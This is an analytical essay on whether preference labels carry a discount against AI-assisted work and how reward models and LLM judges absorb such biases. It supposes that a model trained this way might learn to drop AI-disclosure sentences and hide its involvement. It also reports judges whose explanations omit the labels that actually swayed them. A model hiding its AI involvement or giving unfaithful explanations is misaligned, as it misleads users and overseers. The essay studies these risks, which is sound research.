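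Even a negative $B$ doesn't prove that there is a discount. A preference for responses that endorse a false belief is always a bias, but marked responses may really be better or worse than unmarked ones, and $B$ combines that difference with any discount. In the Queneau experiment, for example, GPT-4 narrowly lost under true labels. That result alone could have meant either that readers applied a discount or that they thought GPT-4 wrote worse.

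### What a reward model can learn from the text

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects labels but the reward model never receives. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The training data doesn't show who gave each label, so the reward model learns to score information about the grant lower for everyone, including the students who need it.

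A rater's belief about AI help is also hidden context, so the reward model can learn the discount only through text features that correlate with that belief. The better a feature predicts the belief, the more of the discount the model learns. Suppose raters suspect AI help in 60% of responses with numbered headings and in 20% of responses without them. The difference is 40 percentage points, so the model learns about 40% of the discount, or −0.11 instead of −0.28. If raters suspected AI help equally often in both groups, the model would learn no discount for headings. The suspicions don't have to be correct, so a person who used numbered headings without AI help would lose the same 0.11.

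A sentence disclosing AI use should be an especially good predictor of the discount, because almost everyone who reads it will believe it. But a language model trained to avoid the discount could leave that sentence out and change nothing else, and so learn to hide AI involvement.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, followed a bias from labels to a trained language model, though the bias concerned gender. They started with a language model's choices between two job recommendations for the same person, one typical for the person's gender and one not. They then flipped choices that went against the stereotype, with a probability they raised in steps from 0 to 1. The researchers trained five ordinary reward models on 400 of these labels, used each one to select recommendations for 2,000 new prompts, and trained language models on the selections.

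As more labels were flipped, the resulting language models gave stereotyped job recommendations more often. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although none of the flipped labels concerned films.

Gaebler and colleagues also trained reward models on labels with the same bias, but gave them only each response's scores on 89 fixed criteria. One criterion measured whether a response treated people differently because of characteristics such as gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. The reward models therefore had no suitable feature from which to learn the bias, and language models trained with their rewards changed little, even when every label fitted the stereotype.

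This is good evidence that a bias in labels can affect a language model's behaviour, and that the available features determine how much of the bias carries over. It is weaker evidence about the size of any effect from credit, because the researchers planted the gender bias themselves, and a name and a job title reveal a stereotype much more clearly than prose style reveals AI help.

### A worked example

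A simple example shows how much a discount of 0.28 could change what a language model writes. It rests on five assumptions:

- One style feature, such as a stock opening phrase, marks AI help. Each response either has it or doesn't.
- Responses with and without the feature are equally good, and raters have no other reason to like or dislike it.
- The reward model learns the raters' win rates exactly.
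- Before training, the language model uses the feature in half of its responses to each prompt.
- Training reaches the ideal result, scaling each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, with the strength of training, $\beta$, set to 10.

Suppose raters apply the discount in only a tenth of the pairs that differ in the feature, perhaps because they rarely notice it. Responses with the feature win 43% of the time in that tenth and 50% in the rest, which averages 49.3%. The reward model learns a weight for the feature equal to the log-odds of this win rate, about −0.028. If raters apply the discount in all of the pairs that differ in the feature, the win rate is 43% and the weight is −0.28.

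Training multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{10w}$, where $w$ is the feature's weight. The odds start at 1 to 1. The rarely applied discount gives a weight of −0.028, which lowers the odds to about 0.76 to 1, so the feature's share of responses drops from 50% to 43%. That discount changes fewer than one label in a hundred among these pairs, but it changes the style of about one response in fourteen. A weight of −0.28 lowers the odds to about 0.06 to 1 and the share to 6%.

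The result also depends on how common the feature was before training:

| Share before training | Share after, discount in a tenth of pairs | Share after, discount in all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 6% |
| 90% | 87% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If every response has the feature, they all lose the same amount of reward. The discount then multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor in training, and rescaling cancels it. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change includes the share of responses with the feature multiplied by the share without it, which is zero when either share is zero. A language model that always sounds like a chatbot has no responses in another style for training to make more likely. If 99% of its responses have the feature, training can make the remaining 1% more likely, but even a large discount leaves the feature in most of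 its writing.

### How strong training is

Researchers often report the strength of training as a coefficient, equal to 1 divided by the $\beta$ used here, on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a coefficient of 0.02, or a $\beta$ of 50. At that strength, the feature's share would fall from 50% to 20% in the ideal result if raters applied the discount in a tenth of pairs, and to almost nothing if they applied it in all of them. Actual training may stop well short of the ideal result.

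Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as changing the strength of training. Two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different language models if their scores differ in scale.

Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose a system picks the best of 16 drafts, half of which have the feature on average, and the scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of −0.028 would lower the feature's share among the winning drafts from 50% to about 49%, and a weight of −0.28 would lower it to about 38%. But if the drafts' scores were otherwise tied, either weight would make the system choose a draft without the feature whenever there was one.

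Shapira and colleagues tested how reward gaps relate to sycophantic behaviour. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made sycophantic answers more common as the number of drafts grew, while on the rest it made them less common.

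That simple rule can fail when training is strong. A discount on AI style may not make the style rarer if the very best responses have it. Suppose every unmarked response scores 1, while 95% of marked responses score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Marked responses then average only 0.15. If they make up half of the responses at first, training with a $\beta$ of 1 reduces their share to 42%. With a $\beta$ of 10, nearly all responses are marked, because strong training concentrates on the few that score 3. Shapira and colleagues give the same kind of counterexample.

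### Where real reward models may differ

The assumption that a reward model learns the raters' win rates exactly is doubtful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices with those of reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. Reward models can therefore give a feature much more weight than people do, or favour it when people slightly dislike it. The learned weight for signs of AI help could likewise be more or less negative than −0.28, or even positive.

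Raters may also like the feature for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train those reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list-like structure, that response won 65.5% of the time, a lead of 0.64 in log-odds. If raters had taken 0.28 off such responses because lists reminded them of chatbots, their liking for lists alone would have been worth 0.92. Training on these labels would still produce more lists, so a language model could become more chatbot-like even though its raters applied a discount.

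### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Random mistakes mostly shrink the score differences a reward model learns. Suppose one response has a true reward 1 point higher than another and should win 73% of the time. If coin flips decide a quarter of the labels, it wins 67% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.72. The better response still scores higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

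Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate this kind of noise well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to the result with clean labels. A model trained on entirely random labels scored 0.532, barely better than guessing.

Opposite attitudes to AI would cancel out. If half of the raters took 0.28 off responses with the feature and the other half added 0.28, those responses would win 50% of the time against equally good responses without it, and the reward model would learn to give the feature no weight.

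If most raters mark down AI-assisted work, more labels only make the reward model's estimate of the discount more precise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training fits the reward model to the win rates in the data as closely as the model allows. If the discount has lowered a win rate from 50% to 43%, the reward model will converge on 43%.

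Detecting a small discount takes a large dataset. With about 200 independent comparisons between equally good responses that differ in the feature, a win rate of 43% is two standard errors below 50%. For a win rate of 49.3% to be that far below, it takes about 20,000 comparisons. A developer with a small dataset might therefore miss a weak discount that a reward model would reliably learn from a larger dataset.

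Hiring more raters from the same place may add less information than it seems to. In an illustrative calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. Judgements by raters who share an employer, instructions and complaints about chatbots might well be correlated in this way, though nobody has measured this for preference labelling.

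The labels also can't show how many raters are responsible. Suppose a tenth of raters always reject the response with the feature, while the rest don't care about it. Between two equally good responses, the one with the feature wins 45% of the time, and the learned weight is −0.20. The labels would look the same if every rater marked the feature down by 0.20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, so the ranking depends on how often raters reject a response, not how strongly they feel about it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two responses can't identify hidden types of rater, and developers would need rankings of at least three responses to tell them apart.

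## What existing preference data and unlabelled comparisons show

A reward model can learn a credit discount only from mixed pairs, and many well-known preference datasets contain few of them. In the HelpSteer3 data (Wang and colleagues), AI models wrote both responses. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people likewise voted on answers from two anonymous models, both with web search. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), volunteers wrote an assistant's replies themselves and then ranked them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned upvotes on Reddit stories into preference labels. The table compares these datasets and adds pairs that a developer labels by source, always counting the human text as the winner.

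| Data | Who wrote the responses | What raters knew | Are mixed pairs likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues | Language models | Both responses came from AI | No |
| Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues | Language models with web search | Both responses came from AI | No, but visible tool use can differ |
| OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues | Mostly volunteers | Contributors were not allowed to paste in chatbot text | Sometimes, when a reply looked pasted |
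| LitBench training pairs, Fein and colleagues | Reddit users before 2023 | Nothing about how the author wrote the story | Hardly ever |
| LitBench test pairs, Fein and colleagues | Reddit users from 2023 on | Nothing about how the author wrote the story | Possibly |
| Pairs labelled by source | One person and one model | There were no raters | Every pair mixes sources, but nobody judged it |

### Volunteers who rank each other's replies

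OpenAssistant was a public effort to build a chatbot from freely shared data. More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and people submitted about 95% of its 161,443 messages. A volunteer could write a question, answer one as the assistant, or rank several answers to the same question.

The project credited authors with points when other volunteers ranked their replies highly, and the points counted towards leaderboards. Volunteers who ranked replies therefore helped decide the authors' rewards, which HelpSteer3 raters cannot do.

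ChatGPT was already in wide use at the time, and some volunteers pasted in its answers. The guidelines told them not to copy text from other sources without editing it, and added in bold, "This includes ChatGPT." Moderators banned people they caught and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues accept that these measures can't have removed all of the AI text.

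A volunteer who compared a reply that looked pasted from ChatGPT with an honest one might well have felt that only one author had done the work. But a low rank for the suspicious reply wouldn't prove that, because the guidelines told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the rules, and pasting broke the rules. Replies that someone drafted with ChatGPT and then edited would be better evidence, since the wording of the ban seems to allow them, but the project had no reliable way to identify them.

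Suspicions that a reply was AI-written must also have been unreliable, because a volunteer who followed the guidelines conscientiously could easily sound like a chatbot. The guidelines encouraged lists and other formatting, and on risky subjects such as medicine they required volunteers to warn that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong.

The team trained reward models on these rankings, so any discount in the rankings could have passed into a language model. Users described the resulting models as less robotic than commercial ones, but this evidence is anecdotal. The models had also learned by imitating replies written by people, which could explain the difference without any discount. Kilcher and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had OpenAI's. They suspect this was partly because the rankings covered human replies rather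 than their own model's outputs.

### Votes that also reward the author

An upvote on Reddit makes a story more visible and adds to its author's public score. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote the story might therefore not upvote it, even if they enjoyed it.

LitBench draws on a forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Fein and colleagues paired stories that shared a prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. The stories in their 43,827 training pairs date from before 2023, mostly from 2014 to 2022. Readers then had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had written a story, so these labels can't reflect much of a discount for AI use. The stories in the 2,480 test pairs are more recent. The researchers describe them as human-written too, but by then people could have posted chatbot-written stories, and readers could have suspected that they had.

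Even so, the test pairs might not show a discount. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, to ensure that enough people had read them. If readers stopped upvoting a suspected AI story at three, it never entered the dataset, even as the loser, so the filter would remove the clearest cases of a discount.

Two older datasets need the same check on dates. Fein and colleagues say that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset also draws on Reddit, and Stack Exchange Preferences covers questions about software. Votes cast after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might reflect suspicion of a chatbot, but earlier votes are unlikely to.

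Nobody seems to have measured directly whether people downvote posts they suspect are AI-written. The closest evidence is in *Too Good to Be Real?*, a study of 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu that ranked the answers to each question by votes. Answers that moved people or put things memorably tended to rank higher, while those with more explicit claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning ranked slightly lower. When the researchers asked AI models to write more popular answers, the models added more of that explicit reasoning.

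So voters slightly disfavoured a habit that is common in AI writing. Suspicion of AI could be part of the reason, but people on these sites may simply prefer a good anecdote to a careful argument. The answers also date back to 2020, when hardly anyone would have suspected that a chatbot wrote them.

### Pairs that nobody judged

A developer can create preference pairs without raters by matching each human text with a model's response to the same prompt and always labelling the human text as the winner. A reward model trained on these pairs will learn to score text lower when it shows signs of AI, even though no rater marked any text down.

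The effect can be large. Suppose 80% of the AI texts and 20% of the human texts have numbered headings. In 64% of pairs only the AI text has headings, and in 4% only the human text does. Among pairs where only one text has headings, that text loses 94% of the time. If headings are the only feature the reward model can use, it will learn a weight of −2.77 for them, about ten times in size the 0.28 that the Queneau experiment suggests for an authorship label. Anyone who tested this reward model without knowing how the developer had built the data could easily mistake the result for a strong human prejudice.

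According to Wang and colleagues, two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, use judgements from GPT-4 instead of human raters, and GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. The popular Skywork collection combines data from human and AI raters, so a bias in a reward model trained on it may come from either kind of rater.

### Guessing the author from the text

Raters in a blind comparison can mark down a text for being AI-written only if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested how well 19 people could tell AI text from human text, using almost 9,000 examples in nine languages. The participants were right 87.6% of the time on average. They were nearly perfect on answers from Zhihu, but close to chance on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets. All of them worked or studied in language technology,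 and the researchers wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so ordinary raters would probably do worse.

A reward model could also detect most of these clues. Human texts tended to include specific names, dates and numbers, and varied more in length and structure. AI texts were more generic and often had bullet points.

Ten annotators then chose their favourites from six sets of texts. Each time, they could pick the human text, an AI text, a second AI text prompted to be more human-like, or none. They generally preferred human text when they could recognise it. On Russian news, for example, the annotator who had identified every human article favoured the human ones, while two less accurate annotators favoured AI. In the sets where human and AI text were harder to tell apart, annotators chose AI text at least two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that people have a social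 or psychological bias towards text they recognise as their peers' work.

The preference for AI text is weaker than it sounds, because two of the three texts on offer came from AI, so random picking would also favour AI two-thirds of the time. Overall, annotators chose the human text in about half of all cases, more than the third expected by chance.

The preference for recognisable human text is real, but it needn't have anything to do with credit. Empty phrases can help an annotator recognise an AI essay, but they are also a good reason to think it worse. The annotators' comments were about quality and authenticity. They said that the human essays were more coherent and sincere, and that the AI essays were wordy and shallow. Recognising text as human also didn't always lead annotators to prefer it. On 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, where some of the human answers were mean-spirited,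 three of the four annotators preferred the AI answers.

The raters in *Too Good to Be Real?* judged human-likeness and preference separately. They rated the real user's answer as more human than the AI answer in 93.3% of 134 comparisons, but preferred the AI answer in 60.4%, so in more than half of the comparisons they preferred the answer that seemed less human.

This is good evidence that suspicion of AI doesn't usually decide the choice. It doesn't rule out a smaller discount, because the AI answers might have won by more if nobody had suspected them. The researchers also cut excessive explanation from the AI answers. Raters then judged the AI answers more human than the human-written ones in 31.1% of comparisons, up from 6.7%, and preferred them in 67.4%, also an increase. A discount could explain the increase in preference, but that increase is within the margin of error, and raters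 may just have liked the shorter explanations.

Unlike the experiments with authorship labels, neither study can separate the effect of beliefs about authorship from the effect of the text, so neither can isolate the effect of credit. People who held different beliefs usually read different texts or differed in how well they could spot AI. Neither study measured how much credit people thought an author deserved, and a preference for fellow humans could produce the same choices even if people didn't consider effort.

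### Lists, jargon and citations

The available labels suggest that raters don't generally dislike text that looks machine-made. The multilingual study identified bullet points as a sign of AI, yet structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues took from Skywork. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but Skywork also includes AI labels, so the 65.5% may partly reflect choices made by language models. Some of the human raters were also following instructions about formatting. One of Skywork's sources is the HelpSteer2 data, and the guidelines in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told raters to prefer the better-formatted response when the prompt didn't ask for a particular format, and ranked formatting above clarity.

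A second test by Bharadwaj and colleagues used human raters instead of AI labels. A language model rewrote responses to add lists while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and people on Prolific, who knew they were judging AI responses, chose between the versions. They favoured the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, so the preference for structure doesn't come only from AI raters.

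This is evidence that raters don't generally dislike AI-looking text, at least where the look is useful to the reader. We can learn little from it about credit, because the raters had no human author to compare with the AI. Someone who likes lists from a chatbot could still resent them in a colleague's report.

Search Arena shows how people react when a model visibly relies on a tool. Miroyan and colleagues analysed over 12,000 votes by adding features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry model. Answers with more citations tended to get more votes. The coefficient was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit ahead in citations on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of the time instead of 50%. A version of one model that took in more search results won 63.9% of its comparisons on average, against 57.6% for a version that took in fewer.

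People seem to have treated citations as a sign of quality without always checking them, which appears to have favoured the tool. In a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285).

These results are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. The users had also opened a search tool, so they presumably wanted sources. But if people felt that an answer was less earned because the model had looked things up, at least some sign of that would probably appear here. One type of source, Wikipedia, did go with fewer votes, perhaps because its articles are often too broad or out of date for the question.

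The effort heuristic could also explain these votes. A long row of citations may look like hard work, and if people were rewarding the model for apparent effort, irrelevant citations would help too, as they did. We can't tell from the votes whether people trusted the cited answers more or were impressed by the work, but visible tool use helped either way.

### The reasons raters give

Raters' written reasons can reveal motives that their choices alone don't. A rater who writes that a response "sounds robotic" dislikes its style, while one who calls it lazy is closer to judging effort. In a mixed pair, a remark that the author "just used ChatGPT" would be better evidence of a credit discount, particularly if the rater found nothing wrong with the text.

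The published analyses weren't designed to find such remarks. Wang and colleagues searched the HelpSteer3 reasons for common words associated with five qualities. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the reasons, words about coherence in 49.5% and words about length or detail in 31.2%. The word lists include "wrong", "clear" and "concise", but nothing about sounding like AI.

For the older HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues had a language model check whether the reasons mentioned any of 24 other factors. Only 5.9% mentioned a stylistic one, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive. The factor "match_human_style", which appeared in 1% of reasons, refers to matching the style of the user's prompt rather than sounding human. Neither analysis includes a count of remarks on AI-sounding text, so the low figure for style doesn't show that raters didn't notice such text.

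A researcher could search the reasons raters gave in the public HelpSteer3 data for words such as "robotic", "generic" or "lazy". The raters also scored each response for correctness and clarity, so the researcher could check whether responses described this way lost to responses that scored no better. This would show whether the complaint affected preferences separately from those scores. Both responses came from AI, so the result would still mostly be evidence about style.

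HelpSteer3 raters were told to avoid vague statements and phrases like "I think that", so they had little room to say that an answer felt unearned. Finding few such remarks would therefore be weak evidence that raters didn't feel this way.

Most reward models learn only from raters' choices, but some also learn from their reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that write a critique of two responses before picking one. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 had only labels and came from sources that included Skywork and LitBench's Reddit votes. If raters had complained about AI-sounding prose, a model like this could learn to repeat the complaint in its own critiques, where developers could read it. The same dislike would be much harder to spot if raters had expressed it only through their votes.

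## Tests on reward models and LLM judges

A reward model that had learned to discount AI-assisted work would score a text with signs of AI use lower than an equally good text without them. Researchers have rarely tested reward models for this. Most have tested LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score texts in place of human raters, and most of these tests change an authorship label while keeping the text the same.

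Such tests are easy to run but provide indirect evidence. The responses in preference data rarely carry authorship labels, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn how to score labelled text. If it has learned from raters to mark down AI-assisted work, the effect should appear first in its scores for unlabelled text.

### Judges that see an authorship label

Haverals and Martin gave 13 language models the same choices between passages by Queneau and GPT-4 that they gave their human participants. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. All 13 models shifted more than the human average.

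Human participants may have deferred to Queneau's name, but that can't fully explain the models' shift. The researchers repeated the test with labels that called the machine "an award-winning AI", and then with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The shift was about as large both times.

The result isn't specific to GPT-4's writing either. In a second study, 14 models each rewrote the bus story in all 30 styles, and each then judged every version against Queneau's. Over 17,596 choices, swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 25.8 points. The effect ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to about 7 points against it, depending on which model judged and which wrote.

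Other studies have used more than two labels. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They added invented source labels after the texts: human author, human expert, language model or unknown. Both judges favoured human authors over language models, and language models over unknown sources. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges, which also favoured the human label over the language-model one.

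The expert label ranked highest, but the evidence for that is limited. The researchers tested it only on GPT-4o and only on the explanations, and both papers report the same figure, an 18-point shift compared with an unknown source.

The table converts these shifts into the effect per label, calculated as it was for human readers.

| Judge | Texts | Effect per label (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 556 people | Queneau and GPT-4 | 0.28 |
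| 13 models | Queneau and GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| 14 models | Queneau and 14 models | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench stories | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench stories | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Reddit explanations | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reddit explanations | 0.12 |

Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias, but that conclusion depends on which humans the models are compared with. The Mechanical Turk workers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment showed effects of 0.67 to 0.81, about the same as those of the 13 models.

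The effect nearly disappears for explanations. Swapping the human and language-model labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first explanation by only four percentage points. Judges seem to rely on the label mainly when a text can't be checked for correctness.

The order of the labels also fits poorly with the idea that the judges mark down work for lack of credit. A text from an unknown source might have a human author, so a judge that marks down unearned work should score it above a text by a language model, but the judges scored it lower. Their order looks more like a ranking of trustworthiness, with an expert at the top and the unknown source at the bottom. However, the bottom two labels were only two to five points apart, and the invented statement described the unknown source as having "generated" the text, which may have suggested a machine.

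Judges also react to labels unrelated to AI use. GPT-4o's choices between explanations shifted by 30 points when the labels dating them to 1950 and 2025 were swapped. Qwen3-235B's choices between stories shifted by 74 points when the labels called one author educated and the other uneducated. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Labels that name only AI models involve no human author to credit, so part of the reaction to "AI-generated" may be a general tendency to follow labels.

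Newer judges may be less influenced by authorship labels. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 and found that none was biased by the claim that a famous model had written the worse answer. However, they instructed the judges to ignore model names, and they didn't test a label saying that a human had written the answer.

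### Reasons that change with the label

Haverals and Martin also asked the models to explain each choice. In 5,846 cases, a model chose between the same two passages once with true labels and once with swapped labels, and explained both choices. The model switched to the other passage when the labels changed in 32.5% of these cases.

Its reasons usually switched too. The lipogram, which had to avoid the letter "e", is an extreme example. The models chose GPT-4's version, which breaks this rule, in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. One model praised it for leaving out the letter "e". Human raters had not been lenient in this way.

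The researchers used three language models to sort the explanations by the kind of argument they made. Arguments about following the rules of the style switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other in 30.1% of cases, compared with only 9.0% for arguments about clarity. Nearly all the switches favoured the passage with the human label.

The six kinds of argument concerned rules, vocabulary, voice, clarity, originality and genre, not effort or what a writer deserved. If the models marked work down because they thought the writer deserved less credit, their explanations don't show it.

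These explanations are poor evidence of why a judge made its choice. The models wrote them after choosing, and in both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues the judges hardly ever mentioned the authorship labels that had changed their verdicts (the highest rate for any judge was 2%). The explanations could just as easily omit a judgement about credit. A developer who checks a judge by reading its explanations would therefore miss most of the effect.

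### Help from AI and work done by AI

So far, the labels have presented each text as written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. The pay experiments were about people who use AI for part of their work, and a judge could mark down text labeled as AI-written without marking down text labeled as AI-assisted.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested the two separately. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI, and replaced only that statement. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions from 0 to 10 in 23,652 reviews. The table compares each statement with one saying the authors used no AI. The ranges cover all reviewers and both ways of asking for a rating.

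| What the statement says AI did | Change in average rating | Reviewers with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrote code | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0 of 4 |
| Helped with design, analysis and interpretation | −0.05 to +0.05 | 0 of 4 |
| Planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step | −0.48 to +0.03 | 3 of 6 |
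| Did everything, including the ideas | −4.12 to −0.22 | 6 of 6 |

All six reviewers marked papers down when AI had done everything, so their lack of reaction to AI help can't be explained by their ignoring the statement. It also isn't just a result of coarse ratings. One of the reviewers, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, so the average over those ratings can show very small changes. That average fell for 144 of the 150 papers when AI had planned and run the experiments. It changed by no more than 0.02 points when AI had helped with writing, code or research.

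These reviewers lowered their ratings only when AI took over the research, not when it wrote the code and helped interpret the results. If they had learned that less human work deserves a lower rating, they should have taken at least a little off for that help too. Human readers behaved somewhat similarly in the experiment by Li and colleagues, rating essays lower when ChatGPT had written the draft but not significantly lower when it had polished one. The large label effects in the Queneau experiments are thus weak evidence about AI-assisted work, because those labels described work done entirely by AI.

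Leysen and colleagues note that in the news experiment by Cheong and colleagues, both human readers and two language models rated an article slightly lower when it had a note about AI help.

Even the penalty for AI-run research may have little to do with credit. Jev's average rating fell by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT as the AI that ran the experiments, but by 0.32 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. The authors had done the same share of the work each time, so credit can't explain the gap, though a difference in trust could. The statement that AI did everything was also the only disclosure of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, and a reviewer might mark the paper down for that reason.

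Small penalties can still decide close cases. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers, then added a disclosure that AI had run the experiments to one accepted paper at a time. The disclosure had lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings by only 0.19 points on average, but it raised the rejection rate for these papers by 18 percentage points beyond what reviewing them again would have caused. With Jev's finer average ratings, the increase was 77 percentage points. Reward models also give finely graded scores, so even a small learned penalty could change which of many similar responses scores highest.

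### AI text without a label

Reward models usually score responses without an authorship label, so tests on unlabelled text are closer to how developers use these models. These tests show little sign that the models mark down AI-assisted work, and some suggest that they favour it.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a human researcher and three AI models each wrote one plan. Four human and two AI reviewers scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

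| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The two AI reviewers scored AI-written plans almost a full point higher than human-written ones, although both correctly identified the source of all 32 plans. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The scoring gap was just as large in a separate run in which an AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing who had written them.

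If the AI reviewers had learned to discount AI-assisted work, they should have given lower scores to plans that looked AI-written. The gap in scores does not look like such a penalty, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only eight projects. A discount could still exist but be outweighed by a stronger preference for AI writing. The scoring guide rewarded clear phases and detailed lists of tools, and the AI reviewers gave AI-written plans nearly full marks for structure.

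The Queneau experiments' results for unlabelled passages are less clear. The 13 models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for people, which might suggest a mild dislike of AI writing. But when the AI passages came from 14 different models, the judges chose them 54.5% of the time.

The closest evidence on reward models comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models favoured features such as length and jargon that people slightly disliked. So trained models often seem to prefer AI-style writing when it isn't labelled as AI-written, even though judges mark it down when it is.

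### Where the reaction to labels comes from

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned a human prejudice against artificial creativity during training, partly from preference data. Their experiments can't test this because they used only finished models and didn't compare them with the same models before preference training.

A model's reaction to AI labels could instead come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, where people often complain about AI writing. The model could learn from it that criticism tends to follow the words "AI-generated", even if no rater had marked anything down. Pretraining is a more plausible source of the reaction than preference data, because labels hardly ever appear in preference data.

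Human raters could also contribute to the bias through preference training, even if none of them ever penalised AI work. Haverals and Martin point out that this training rewards models for agreeing with people, which may teach them to defer to anything human.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its fully trained version. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, made this comparison for other kinds of cue. They gave five pairs of models multiple-choice questions containing misleading cues, such as a user's wrong guess or an irrelevant fact. Four of the five base models followed the cues less than 4% as often as their trained versions. The fifth, Qwen's base model, followed them more often than its trained version.

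This suggests that later training matters a great deal, but not that preference labels are responsible. The researchers could also test OLMo-2 between training stages. The share of its correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% when the model learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. This result comes from only one model family, and none of the cues was an authorship label.

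*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about cognitive biases. After models were trained on each other's instruction data, models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Both findings could be right if later training makes a model more likely to act on cues in general, while pretraining determines which cues it treats as good or bad.

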